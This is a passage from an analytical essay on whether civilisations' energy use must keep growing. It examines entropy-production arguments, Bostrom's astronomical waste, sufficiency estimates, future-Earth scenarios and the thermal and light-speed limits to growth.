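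*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might spread between the stars with only a faint signature, and that easily detectable Type III civilisations might be rare or absent. Civilisations could therefore be expanding even though we see no sign of them. But if the machines are faint because they produce little waste heat, they are not using much energy either.

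### Maximum entropy production

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin argue in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) that climbing the Kardashev scale of energy use is "not optional or cultural" for any long-lived technological life. They rely on a proposed law under which a system with energy flowing through it takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest. Sunlight leaves the Sun's surface at about 5,800 kelvin. A swarm of collectors around the Sun that absorbed this light and shed it as heat at 300 kelvin would send out about 19 times as much entropy as it took in. If the law holds and life is able to build such swarms, it should tend to do so.

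The law concerns total dissipation, regardless of population. Han and colleagues expect dissipation to move out of living bodies into factories, power stations and data centres, where about 96% of human energy use already takes place. Most of the growth would therefore be in energy use per person.

Their evidence comes from experiments with silver particles in alcohol. They placed the mixture in two vials, each with a pair of electrodes, and connected the vials side by side to one power supply through a resistor that capped the current. The voltage pulls the particles into chains, which conduct. When a chain forms in one vial, most of the voltage shifts to the resistor, leaving too little for a chain to form in the other. Usually one vial ended up with nearly all the current. The final current averaged 97.6% of the maximum the circuit allowed, compared with 96.6% with a single vial, a difference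 within the scatter of the measurements. At very high voltage, chains formed in both vials.

It is a long way from there to a Dyson swarm. If the supply has voltage *V*, the resistor has resistance *R* and the vials together have resistance *r*, the circuit produces heat at a rate of

*V*² ÷ (*R* + *r*).

Once the electric field has formed the chains, ordinary circuit theory explains the result, because anything that lowers *r* raises the total. The total also cannot exceed a fixed limit, *V*² ÷ *R*. A civilisation climbing the Kardashev scale has to find new sources of energy after using up the old ones, and nothing in the vials corresponds to that.

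Han and colleagues themselves warn that the argument can become circular. Whatever rate of entropy production a system reaches, someone can always say that it was the maximum the constraints allowed. They chose a circuit because they could calculate its maximum beforehand, which nobody can do for a civilisation. If humanity's energy use levelled off at 30 terawatts, a defender of the law could count low birth rates or contentment among the constraints, even though the law had not predicted anything.

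Their timetable is even less impressive. They fit past energy use with a curve that grows by 1.5% a year, *P* = e^(0.015*t*), where *P* is in watts and *t* is the calendar year. On this curve, energy use matches the sunlight reaching Earth around 2600, the Sun's output around 4100 and the Galaxy's around 5600. The same curve gives about one watt for all of humanity in the year 1, a hundredth of what one body uses. Elsewhere they allow 3,000 to 10,000 years between Type I and Type II, but the curve gives only 1,500.

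They describe the field as heavily debated and "not generally accepted", and they conclude that the law is probabilistic. A tendency across many systems does not mean that a particular species must follow it. The best reply is that a species that held back would lose out to one that did not, as the second vial loses out to the first. The mathematician Alfred Lotka argued in 1922 that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more energy, where competing alternatives exist. But this is the selection argument again, and a species with no rival for its star's light would not face that pressure.

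### The value of unused starlight

Some philosophers think a civilisation ought to expand even without pressure to do so. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that every year in which starlight goes unused is a loss, because its energy could have supported people with lives worth living. He uses estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, so on these estimates each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

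In Bostrom's figure, all the growth comes from population. If the star is like the Sun, each simulated person gets 38 watts, less than half the power a human body uses. Compared with today, population would be about 1.2 quadrillion times larger and energy use per person 65 times smaller. People who find 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts per person ridiculous can't object to Bostrom's figure on the same grounds, though they may well doubt that simulated people are possible or that simulating them creates lives of value.

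For readers with that doubt, Bostrom gives a more cautious estimate of ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would still hold 10²³ people, and the loss from delay would still be enormous. But ten billion people living as we do would need only a tiny fraction of a star's output. Without simulated minds, the argument supports settling many stars but gives little reason to enclose any of them.

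Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of fast growth. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he reckons that cutting the risk of never expanding by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the loss if expansion fails, as it would if humanity died out. A civilisation that accepted Bostrom's argument might keep its energy use steady for a very long time while it made itself safe.

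Bostrom's conclusion depends on adding up welfare across people and on not discounting the future much. He says it would still hold with some discounting, but the arithmetic supports this only if the rate is low. At 1% a year, 10²⁵ lives lived 3,000 years from now count for as much as a trillion lives today, but at 2% they count for less than one.

People who care only about those who exist now, or who will exist anyway, have less reason to create vast populations. Bostrom thinks they might still want the energy for themselves if they expect to live long enough to use it. He concedes that extra wealth adds little to well-being once basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn energy into longer lives and greatly enlarged minds, and he sees no clear reason why the benefits of these should fall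 off sharply. In that case, energy use per person would grow.

We can't predict what people will do from this moral argument, because people often fail to act on good moral arguments and many would reject this one. Selection partly overcomes this problem, because only a few people need to accept the argument. A group that accepted it and began to settle other stars could end up with most of them, even if everyone else rejected its reasoning. For the group to build swarms as well, its colonies would have to keep wanting and creating more people for thousands of years after the founders had died.

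## The case that demand levels off

Every argument for expansion depends on people or machines continuing to want more energy for thousands of years. Kopparapu and colleagues doubt that they would. They calculate that a large population needs close to the amount of energy humanity already uses to live well.

### Enough for ten billion people

The group counts 75 gigajoules per person a year as enough to live well, a figure from research on the point at which using more energy stops improving well-being. At that level, ten billion people would need 750 exajoules a year. Solar panels on 3% of Earth's land would supply that, even at the low yield the group assumes. Thirty billion people would need 2,250 exajoules a year and 8.9% of the land, roughly the area of China and India combined. Better panels or fusion power would reduce these areas.

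The two populations would use 24 and 71 terawatts, compared with the 20 terawatts humanity used in 2024. If energy use grew 2% a year, it would pass 24 terawatts in about eight years and 71 terawatts in a little over sixty.

Kopparapu and colleagues compare these needs with two thresholds. At about 3 × 10²³ joules a year, waste heat would add significantly to climate warming, whatever the source of the energy. At about 5 × 10²⁴ joules a year, a civilisation would use as much energy as its planet receives in sunlight, which is how they define Type I. Sagan's Type I, 10¹⁶ watts, equals 3.2 × 10²³ joules a year, almost the same as the heating threshold. The table also lists the Sun's total output for comparison.

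| | Joules a year | Multiple of what 10 billion people need | Multiple of what 30 billion need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct heating of the climate | 3 × 10²³ | 400 | 133 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 5 × 10²⁴ | 6,700 | 2,200 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 5.4 × 10¹² |

The group writes that human needs fall "several orders of magnitude" below the heating threshold. That slightly overstates the gap, since the factors of 133 and 400 are both between 100 and 1,000. The group calculates that if energy use grew steadily at 2% a year, humanity would reach the threshold in 2338. But people would need uses for that much energy. Ten billion people would each have to use about 950 kilowatts to reach the threshold, more than a hundred times what the average American uses now. At 75 gigajoules per person a year, it would take four trillion people.

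To show how growth might end, Kopparapu and colleagues draw a logistic curve. On such a curve the growth rate falls as energy use approaches a ceiling:

**growth rate = *r* × (1 − *E*/*K*)**

Here *E* is current energy use, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate when *E* is far below *K*. They set the ceiling at 2,250 exajoules and growth at 1% a year. If *r* is exactly 1% and the curve starts from the 604 exajoules of 2022, energy use reaches half the ceiling around 2122 and 90% of it around 2342. They call this a toy projection, which is fair because they chose the ceiling themselves, so the curve illustrates levelling off but gives no reason to expect it.

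Kopparapu and his colleagues conclude that the energy of a whole planet or star would be "unnecessary" even if the population grew substantially. Other species might not need that much energy either, and so could survive without spreading. Centauri Dreams quotes Kopparapu as saying that civilisations "may not feel compelled to expand all over the galaxy", though they might still settle their own planetary system and a few nearby stars.

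### Slow growth or collapse

Haqq-Misra and Baum made a related argument earlier, in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). They answered Hart's puzzle about the absence of extraterrestrials, often called the Fermi paradox, by proposing that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain. They noted that human populations that grow exponentially often outrun their resources, and that some human groups, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not grown that way. If they are right, we can infer only that no fast-growing civilisation has filled the Galaxy and lasted, and slower-growing ones could be common.

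In one version of this proposal, civilisations grow slowly, either from the start or after an early burst. But growth would have to be extremely slow to explain what we see. A civilisation that began in one star system and doubled its number of systems every 27 million years would occupy all hundred billion stars in the galaxy within a billion years. So this version works only if expansion practically stops. Even then, a civilisation could keep using more energy at home, unless whatever ended its expansion also stopped its energy demand from growing.

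In the other version, civilisations grow fast and then collapse. The collapse might come on the home planet, across a planetary system or after a civilisation had filled its galaxy, and it would follow so quickly by astronomical standards that we would probably miss the period of growth. Energy use climbs until resources fail rather than levelling off, so this version is closer to the view that physical limits end growth.

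It matters a great deal how far a civilisation expands before it collapses. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that a civilisation might safely grow exponentially until it had settled its whole solar system. By then it could be using its star's entire output, so its later collapse would not support the view that Type II is out of reach. They also accept that exponential growth might be sustainable even if no civilisation in the Galaxy has managed it.

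### Ten futures for Earth

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu have since tried to describe futures in which growth ends. In a 2025 paper in the *Projections of Earth's technosphere* series, they built ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now.

The researchers started with 16 combinations of economic, political and social systems, such as scarcity or plenty and rule by one, by a few, by all or by nobody. Combining these with 360 sets of technological traits, such as whether most technology stays on Earth, gave 5,760 possible futures. They scored each pair of traits for consistency and threw out the combinations that clashed. For instance, rule by one person doesn't fit a society without hierarchy. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. Merging similar cases left ten scenarios,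 and the researchers wrote a history and chose a population for each.

Three of the ten scenarios stabilise without a collapse, two collapse and then stabilise, one swings between growth and collapse, and four are still growing after a thousand years. The last column of the table gives each scenario's energy use per person.

| Scenario | State after 1,000 years | Population | Joules a year | Watts per person |
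|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land (simple tools and crafts) | Stable after collapse | 4 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2,400 |
| Restoration (repairing nature) | Stable after collapse | 4 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2,400 |
| Golden Age (plenty for all) | Stable | 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2,500 |
| Out of Eden (technology moves off Earth) | Stable | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 2,100 |
| Transhumanism (re-engineered nature, habitable Mars) | Stable | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,400 |
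| Ouroboros (oligarchs and repeated collapse) | Oscillating | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 2,100 |
| Big Brother is Watching (autocracy and rationing) | Growing 0.12% a year | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 2,100 |
| Wild West (competition for scarce resources) | Growing 0.26% a year | 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²¹ | 2,500 |
| Sword of Damocles (fragile life-support technology) | Growing 0.35% a year | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²² | 3,200 |
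| Deus Ex Machina (AI expands across the solar system) | Growing 0.98% a year | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1,600 |

The near-constant energy use per person is an assumption. Haqq-Misra and colleagues multiplied every population by 75 gigajoules a year, and the small differences in the last column come from rounding. They reason that new technology may raise the energy a good life requires while greater efficiency lowers it, and they assume the two effects cancel. The scenarios therefore can't be used to test whether energy use per person levels off. All the variation in total energy use comes from the populations, which range from 400 million to 200 trillion.

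Their conclusion that a civilisation can spread through space without using much more energy also depends on this assumption. In Golden Age, people settle the outer solar system using about a third more energy than humanity uses today. But the calculation includes the same 75 gigajoules for a person living near Neptune as for a person on Earth, and nothing for the journey.

Only Deus Ex Machina passes Type I, on either definition. In this scenario, sentient AI leaves Earth, builds collectors around the Sun and explores beyond the solar system, while humans stay behind in comfort. Biological life is confined to Earth, so most of the 200 trillion inhabitants are presumably artificial. An artificial mind need not use as much energy as a comfortable human.

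Three more scenarios would eventually reach 10¹⁶ watts if they kept growing. Sword of Damocles, growing at 0.35% a year, would reach it about 800 years after the scenario ends. Wild West would take another 1,400 years and Big Brother is Watching another 4,200. Growth of a fraction of a per cent a year is still exponential, even though it looks almost like stability over a thousand years.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and warn against inferring any from how often a feature appears. Nine of the ten scenarios stay below Type I, but that does not make the outcome 90% likely. The scenarios do offer some possible reasons for growth to slow substantially, such as a political decision to limit it or the loss of advanced technology, whereas Kardashev wrote in 1964 that he saw "no reasons" why it should.

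### Simulated collapses

In April 2026, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis published simulations of the ten scenarios from another paper in the *Projections of Earth's technosphere* series. Each simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out, or sooner if a random disaster strikes. After a collapse it loses some of its technology, usually lies dormant for decades and then starts again with a fraction of its original stock. The researchers ran each scenario 200 times, with each run covering a thousand years, and varied most settings slightly between runs.

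Seven of the ten civilisations collapsed in every run, and Transhumanism avoided collapse in about two thirds of its runs. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed and were active for all thousand years. Living with the Land was active for 38% of that time, the lowest share.

Some of these results can be worked out by hand. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with 60 units and runs out again in 24 years. Over a thousand years this pattern gives 384 active years, or 38%. Deus Ex Machina starts with 900 units and uses 1.3 a year, which allows 692 years before the first collapse, and the simulations averaged 689. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up nothing and face no disasters, so they cannot collapse. Blanco and colleagues chose the values for collapse and recovery to suit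 each story, and write that these are "not based on empirical observation".

The model also cannot show whether growth causes collapse. Technology advances by a fixed amount each year, but a civilisation's yearly use of resources stays the same. A fast-growing civilisation therefore runs out no sooner than a stagnant one with the same stock and rate of use. The simulations are more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, using resources more slowly and saving more of them through a collapse usually make the most difference, and near certain parameter values a small improvement turns a mostly dormant civilisation into a mostly active one.

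### A mundane galaxy

Robin Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* applies a principle of "radical mundanity", which holds that the dullest explanation physics allows is probably the right one. On this view, the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and none has technology far beyond ours. Each reaches a plateau in technology and energy use well below Type II. A civilisation that lasts much longer than our few centuries of industry spends nearly all its time on the plateau, so almost every civilisation we might find would already be there.

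Dyson swarms would then be impossible, pointless or both. Corbet suggests that a civilisation with a fairly stable population may have no strong reason to climb the Kardashev scale, and notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. Corbet also argues that the plateau should apply to every species, whatever its biology, because it depends on what science allows anyone to do. That reasoning works for a physical limit but not for one that comes from what people want, and American energy use is evidence only about wants. Another species, or our own descendants, might want more energy than we do.

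Corbet thinks the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that every civilisation refrains from filling the Galaxy with self-copying probes. The suggested reasons are fear of what the probes might become and boredom with what they find. After exploring about 0.1% of the Galaxy and meeting about a hundred civilisations much like itself, a species might decide that the next one was not worth the risk. That is possible, but it requires 100,000 separate civilisations to lose their curiosity in the same way, which is hardly a mundane assumption.

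### Would people stop at enough?

Kopparapu and colleagues show how much energy ten billion people could live well on, but people may want more than that. Even if using more than 75 gigajoules a year doesn't improve people's lives, they may still do so, and the average American uses 266. The world average, about 77, is already slightly above the supposedly sufficient level, although billions of people use far less. If all of those people rose to 75 gigajoules, the average could settle at 75 only if everyone above that level came down to it, which for the average American would mean a cut of 72%.

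One reader of Centauri Dreams made a similar objection in the comments, arguing that energy use per person creeps upwards because very rich people keep acquiring things long after they have enough, and others envy and imitate them. Mining poorer ores and growing food for richer diets would push it up further.

Demand has plenty of room for such creep. If ten billion people lived like the average American, they would use 2,660 exajoules a year, less than 1% of the heating threshold. If they lived like the average Qatari, they would use about 7,500 exajoules a year, or 2.5% of the threshold, which solar panels on 30% of the land could supply. The case for levelling off therefore doesn't depend on demand settling at 75 gigajoules per person, since people could use ten times that much without needing a Dyson swarm.

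Energy use per person has to level off eventually. Worldwide, it has risen by an average of about 0.86% a year since 1965. If that continued, ten billion people would reach the heating threshold in about 700 years. Even at 0.1% a year, they would reach it in about 6,000 years.

Kopparapu and colleagues lean towards the view that life seeks an optimum rather than a maximum, because its surroundings always impose thermodynamic limits. This is a weak reason, since the heating threshold is 133 times the energy thirty billion people need, and a species that grew until heat stopped it would go far beyond any such optimum. Better evidence would come from people who can already afford more energy than they use. Demand may well level off if their consumption has stopped rising because they have all they want, but it may not if they are only using energy more efficiently or importing goods made elsewhere.

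## The case that physical limits end growth

Even if people always wanted more energy, physical limits would eventually stop their energy use from growing by a fixed percentage every year. On a planet, the first limit would be heat, because nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up warming its surroundings, and a planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space.

### The planet's energy balance

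A planet's temperature holds steady when it gives off as much heat as it takes in:

**absorbed sunlight + human power = heat radiated to space**

The radiated heat rises with the fourth power of the temperature, counted from absolute zero. If people release extra heat, the planet warms until its radiation has risen by the same amount. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and reflects the rest, and its surface averages 288 kelvin (15 °C). If humanity adds *P* watts from a source such as nuclear fusion, the new temperature is

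*T* = 288 × (1 + *P* ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁷))^(1/4).

The 288 kelvin figure already includes warming from greenhouse gases, so the formula holds as long as the atmosphere stays the same.

Suppose humanity used 10¹⁶ watts of fusion power, the Type I level. That is 8.3% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, so the planet would have to radiate 8.3% more heat. Temperature rises with the fourth root of radiated heat, and the fourth root of 1.083 is about 1.020, so the surface would warm by about 2%. That is nearly 6 °C, from 288 to 293.8 kelvin. By the same formula, today's 20 terawatts warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) puts present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added.

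### Testing a forecast from 1975

The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, used this balance to work out when growth would have to stop. He assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year, the rate in Western countries at the time. He thought Earth could not warm by more than about 1 °C without severe changes to sea level, cloud and rainfall. By his estimate, that much warming would take 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts, 317 times what humanity then used. At 7% a year, energy use would reach that level in 82 years, around 2054.

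Over the first fifty years of this forecast, 7% annual growth would have raised humanity's energy use from his figure of 6.6 terawatts to about 250 terawatts by 2024, but actual use that year was 20 terawatts.

Von Hoerner also expected a population crisis by 2026. The date came from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), who found that over two thousand years the growth rate of the population had risen in proportion to the population itself. If that continues, the population *N* follows

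*N* = 1 ÷ (*a* × years remaining),

which becomes infinite when no years remain. With von Hoerner's value for *a* of 5 × 10⁻¹² per year, and 3.73 billion people in 1972, 54 years remained. The 1960 paper's full title even names Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, this was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve matched the real population fairly well until about 1993. When the day came, the population was a little over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

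Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, repeated von Hoerner's calculations with newer data. They found that world energy use had grown by about 2.6% a year since 1850 and 2.0% since 1975. They also allowed much more warming than von Hoerner did, 12 °C, based on research into how much heat mammals can survive. They calculated that non-solar energy use would cause this much warming if it reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about 12% of the sunlight reaching Earth.

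Solar power warms the planet less, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. A panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Earth reflects about 31% of the sunlight that reaches it, so it absorbs 69 of every 100 joules. A perfectly black panel absorbs all 100, and only the extra 31 are new heat. The limit for solar power is therefore about three times higher, at 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts, if the panels turn everything they absorb into useful energy. To reach that limit, they would have to cover 40% of the planet.

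The table shows when growth would reach each level. The 7% column starts from von Hoerner's figure for 1972, and the others start from actual energy use in 2015.

| | Watts | At 7% | At 2.6% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat adds significantly to climate change | 10¹⁶ | 2080 | 2260 | 2330 |
| 12 °C of warming, non-solar energy | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2090 | 2290 | 2370 |
| 12 °C of warming, solar energy | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2100 | 2330 | 2430 |
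| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2120 | 2370 | 2470 |

Most of the delay comes from slower growth. At 7% a year, allowing 12 °C of warming instead of 1 °C delays von Hoerner's date by only about 34 years. The lower growth rates delay it by another 200 to 280 years.

Von Hoerner's physics has held up well, but the growth rate he assumed proved wrong within a few decades. The newer dates could be wrong for the same reason. Gurovich's straight line fits the data equally well, and if energy use followed it instead, reaching 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would take 90,000 years.

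Ten billion people would each have to use 2.2 megawatts, roughly 900 times today's average, to reach the 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts that would warm the planet by 12 °C. At today's use per person, reaching that total would take about nine trillion people, and a shortage of food would probably stop population growth on Earth long before then. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that all the land people could farm would feed about 60 billion people at 2012 yields, or 130 billion if yields keep rising, provided everyone ate a vegetarian diet and wasted nothing. Even 130 billion people would each have to use 170 kilowatts, twenty times the American average, to cause that much warming. Heat can therefore stop growth on Earth only if energy use per person first rises far above any level we know.

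### How long a planet stays habitable

Balbi and Lingam apply the energy balance to any Earth-like planet with a civilisation. They assume that the civilisation's energy use grows at a constant rate from humanity's level in 1800, about 0.7 terawatts, that all this energy becomes heat at the surface, and that the planet always reflects 30% of its sunlight.

They use two thresholds for losing habitability. The first is 6 °C of warming, because models of how species depend on one another suggest that a rapid rise of that size could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The second is 42 °C of warming, which would bring Earth's surface to about 330 kelvin. Around that temperature, a planet can enter a "moist greenhouse" state and lose much of its water.

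At 1% growth a year, their formula puts the first threshold about 970 years after 1800 and the second about 1,180. They round this to a thousand years. Humanity's energy use has grown faster than 1% a year since 1800, so starting from today's level, 1% growth would reach the first threshold in about 630 years and the second in about 840. At 2% a year, the rate Gurovich found, these times would be half as long.

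The model leaves out the changes in clouds, ice and water vapour that warming causes. Balbi and Lingam compared their model with detailed climate simulations of the waste heat that heavily industrialised regions might release in 2100. The model gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. If real warming were 50% more than the model predicts, energy use growing at 1% a year would reach a given warming threshold about 40 years sooner, which hardly affects the argument.

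One of their results looks wrong. They calculate that a civilisation confined to its planet could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on the decimal Kardashev scale before the planet became uninhabitable. But 0.9 on that scale is 10¹⁵ watts, which would warm Earth by only 0.6 °C according to their temperature formula. The figure probably comes from a unit error. Their 42 °C threshold corresponds to 8.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.09 on the scale, so a civilisation could slightly exceed Type I on its home planet before heat made it uninhabitable.

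Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, set a much stricter limit of one watt of waste heat per square metre. They give this as 127 terawatts and expect 2% annual growth to reach it within a century. However, that figure is based on the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. One watt per square metre over the whole surface is 510 terawatts, which would take 170 years to reach at 2% growth from their starting point. By the energy balance, that much heat would warm the planet by about 0.3 °C.

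### Time to a limit

All these dates depend on the same calculation. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith write it as

**time to a limit = *k* ÷ growth rate**

where *k* is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use. The table gives *k* for each limit and the years from now at three growth rates.

| Limit | *k* | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C of warming, non-solar energy | 7.0 | 700 | 350 | 230 |
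| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 455 | 300 |
| Boiling oceans | 10.0 | 1,000 | 500 | 330 |
| All the deuterium in the oceans | 19.3–20.4 | 1,930 | 1,000 | 680 |
| The Sun's output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,530 | 1,020 |

Doubling the growth rate halves all the times in the table. At the 15% a year that Nachtrieb and Smith attribute to computing for AI, the oceans would boil in 67 years.

Their figure for boiling oceans is slightly too high. It leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it starts from a planet at about 254 kelvin, although the real surface is at 288. Starting from 288 gives a *k* of 9.3, which brings the date forward by 35 years at 2% growth. At 2.3% it gives about 400 years, close to the physicist Tom Murphy's estimate, reported in UC San Diego Today. Murphy stresses that this is not a prediction. His point is that growth has to end well before then, since nobody would keep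 increasing their energy use until the sea boiled.

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could fuel fusion reactors. The oceans' supply would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only a thousand years if energy use grew by 2% a year. On a planet, waste heat would limit a civilisation's energy use long before the fuel ran out. If humanity got all its energy from deuterium and increased its energy use by 2% a year, the planet would have warmed by 12 °C by the time humanity had used about two millionths of the supply.

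### What people could do about the heat

People could try to keep the planet cool by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space and moving the planet further from its star. To keep the temperature steady, people would have to cut the absorbed sunlight by one watt for every watt they released. Once they released 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, there would be no sunlight left to cut. At 2% growth, they would reach that point only about 85 years after they would have reached the 12 °C limit without these measures.

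Civilisations could also stop growing. Dutil and Dumas describe the Pacific island of Tikopia, where the early settlers cleared forests, eroded the soil and wiped out several bird species. Between about 1000 and 1800, later generations held the population at around 1,300 through infanticide, abortion and a rule that only first-born sons could have children. They also replaced slash-and-burn farming with methods that imitated the natural forest, and got rid of their pigs, which damaged gardens. So a society can reach a limit without collapsing, though the methods may be terrible. It is also easier for about 1,300 people on one island to agree on a limit than for ten billion.

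In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Malani describes a long dispute between natural scientists, who tend to say that finite resources limit growth, and economists, who tend to say that better technology and substitutes can relax those limits. Both groups could be partly right, because output can keep rising after energy use levels off if the economy gets more value from each joule. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* adds damage from waste heat to a model of economic growth and finds that growth can continue in the long run only if people do something about the heat.

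A civilisation could use more energy by using it in space. Heat limits energy use on a planet because the planet's surface area is fixed, but in space people can build as much radiating surface as they have material for. Han and colleagues, who expect energy use to keep growing, suggest radiators in space for this reason. A flat radiator at 300 kelvin, kept edge-on to the Sun, gives off about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides. Radiating 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would take 24 million square kilometres of radiator, roughly the area of North America. People would have to use the energy in space, though, because any power they sent to the ground would turn into heat there.

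They would also have to build quickly. If energy use on Earth reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts and people still wanted 2% growth, they would need another 4.4 × 10¹⁴ watts in space in the first year. That is 22 times humanity's current energy use, with more needed every year after that. They would do better to start centuries earlier, while the amounts were still small.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest that becoming a Type I civilisation may be unsustainable, so that every civilisation either chose not to try or did not survive the attempt. This fits Haqq-Misra and Baum's "sustainability solution". The explanation works only if no civilisation moved its industry off its planet in time, which is a strong assumption because the heat builds up over centuries and anyone can calculate it in advance.

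Moving into space makes the per-person test harder to pass, though. If ten billion people stayed on Earth while humanity's energy use grew to the Sun's output, each person's share would be 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. Each could use about 2.2 megawatts of that on Earth, or one part in 17 billion, and the rest would have to be used for their benefit elsewhere.

### The speed of light

Once a civilisation uses all the energy of its own star, it has to reach other stars to keep growing. The speed of light limits how fast it can do this. Suppose it occupies a sphere of radius *R*, with a volume of (4/3)π*R*³, and the edge moves outwards at the speed of light, *c*. The sphere gains 4π*R*²*c* of volume a year, so as a fraction of its volume it grows by

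4π*R*²*c* ÷ (4/3)π*R*³ = 3*c*/*R*.

If *R* is measured in light years, *c* is one light year per year, so the maximum annual growth rate is 3/*R*. A sphere with a radius of 100 light years can grow by at most 3% a year, and one with a radius of 300 light years by at most 1%. Beyond 300 light years, a civilisation that gets its energy from stars cannot sustain 1% growth, however advanced its ships are.

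Von Hoerner published this argument in 1975 and credited it to the astronomer Frank Drake. He applied it to a population growing by 2% a year, which would reach the limit at 150 light years. He estimated that the sphere would contain 30,000 habitable planets, which the population would fill to Earth's density in about 500 years. Emigration would therefore only delay the population problem. Mullan and Haqq-Misra used growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23%, which extend the delay to between 800 and 1,400 years.

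For energy, Nachtrieb and Smith give a *k* of 43.6 at 1% growth, so a civilisation starting from our energy use would reach the light-speed limit in 4,360 years. It would then be using all the light of about 450,000 stars as bright as the Sun. It would take 3,060 years to reach the whole output of its first star and only 1,300 more to reach that of all the others.

Slower ships make the limit much tighter. If the edge moves at a tenth of the speed of light, 1% growth fails at 30 light years. Von Hoerner describes Dyson's design for a ship driven by hydrogen bombs, which would reach a thirtieth of the speed of light. At that speed, 1% growth fails at 10 light years, and only about a dozen stars lie within that distance.

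Kardashev's date for Type III is therefore impossible. He calculated that 1% growth would take humanity from the power of the Sun to the power of the Galaxy in about 2,600 years, but light from here takes some 75,000 years to reach the Galaxy's far edge. The same hundred-billionfold increase over 75,000 years is growth of only 0.03% a year. Ships would take longer than light, and Balbi and Lingam cite estimates of 10 million to a billion years for settling the whole Galaxy.

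Expansion itself could go on for millions of years. A sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light adds more volume each year than the year before, but its percentage growth keeps falling. At a radius of a million light years, its volume can grow by at most three parts per million a year. Dutil and Dumas similarly conclude that a civilisation could sustain growth over a million years only at a few parts per million a year. They infer that civilisations must stop growing within a few hundred years, but that doesn't follow, because growth could slow gradually as a civilisation spread.

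For a civilisation that already uses all the starlight within its reach, the growth rates of population and energy use per person cannot add up to more than 3*c*/*R*. At a radius of 30,000 light years, that is at most 0.01% a year, and less in practice because the Galaxy is a thin disc, so a sphere of that radius would be mostly empty. If the population grew by even 0.1% a year, energy use per person would have to fall every year.

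## Will population keep growing?

Since 1965, population growth has added more to humanity's energy use than rising use per person has. Demographers now expect the population to stop growing, probably within this century. If it then shrinks, total energy use will grow only if use per person rises faster than the population falls.

### The next few decades

The United Nations' latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), show the world's population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. They put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

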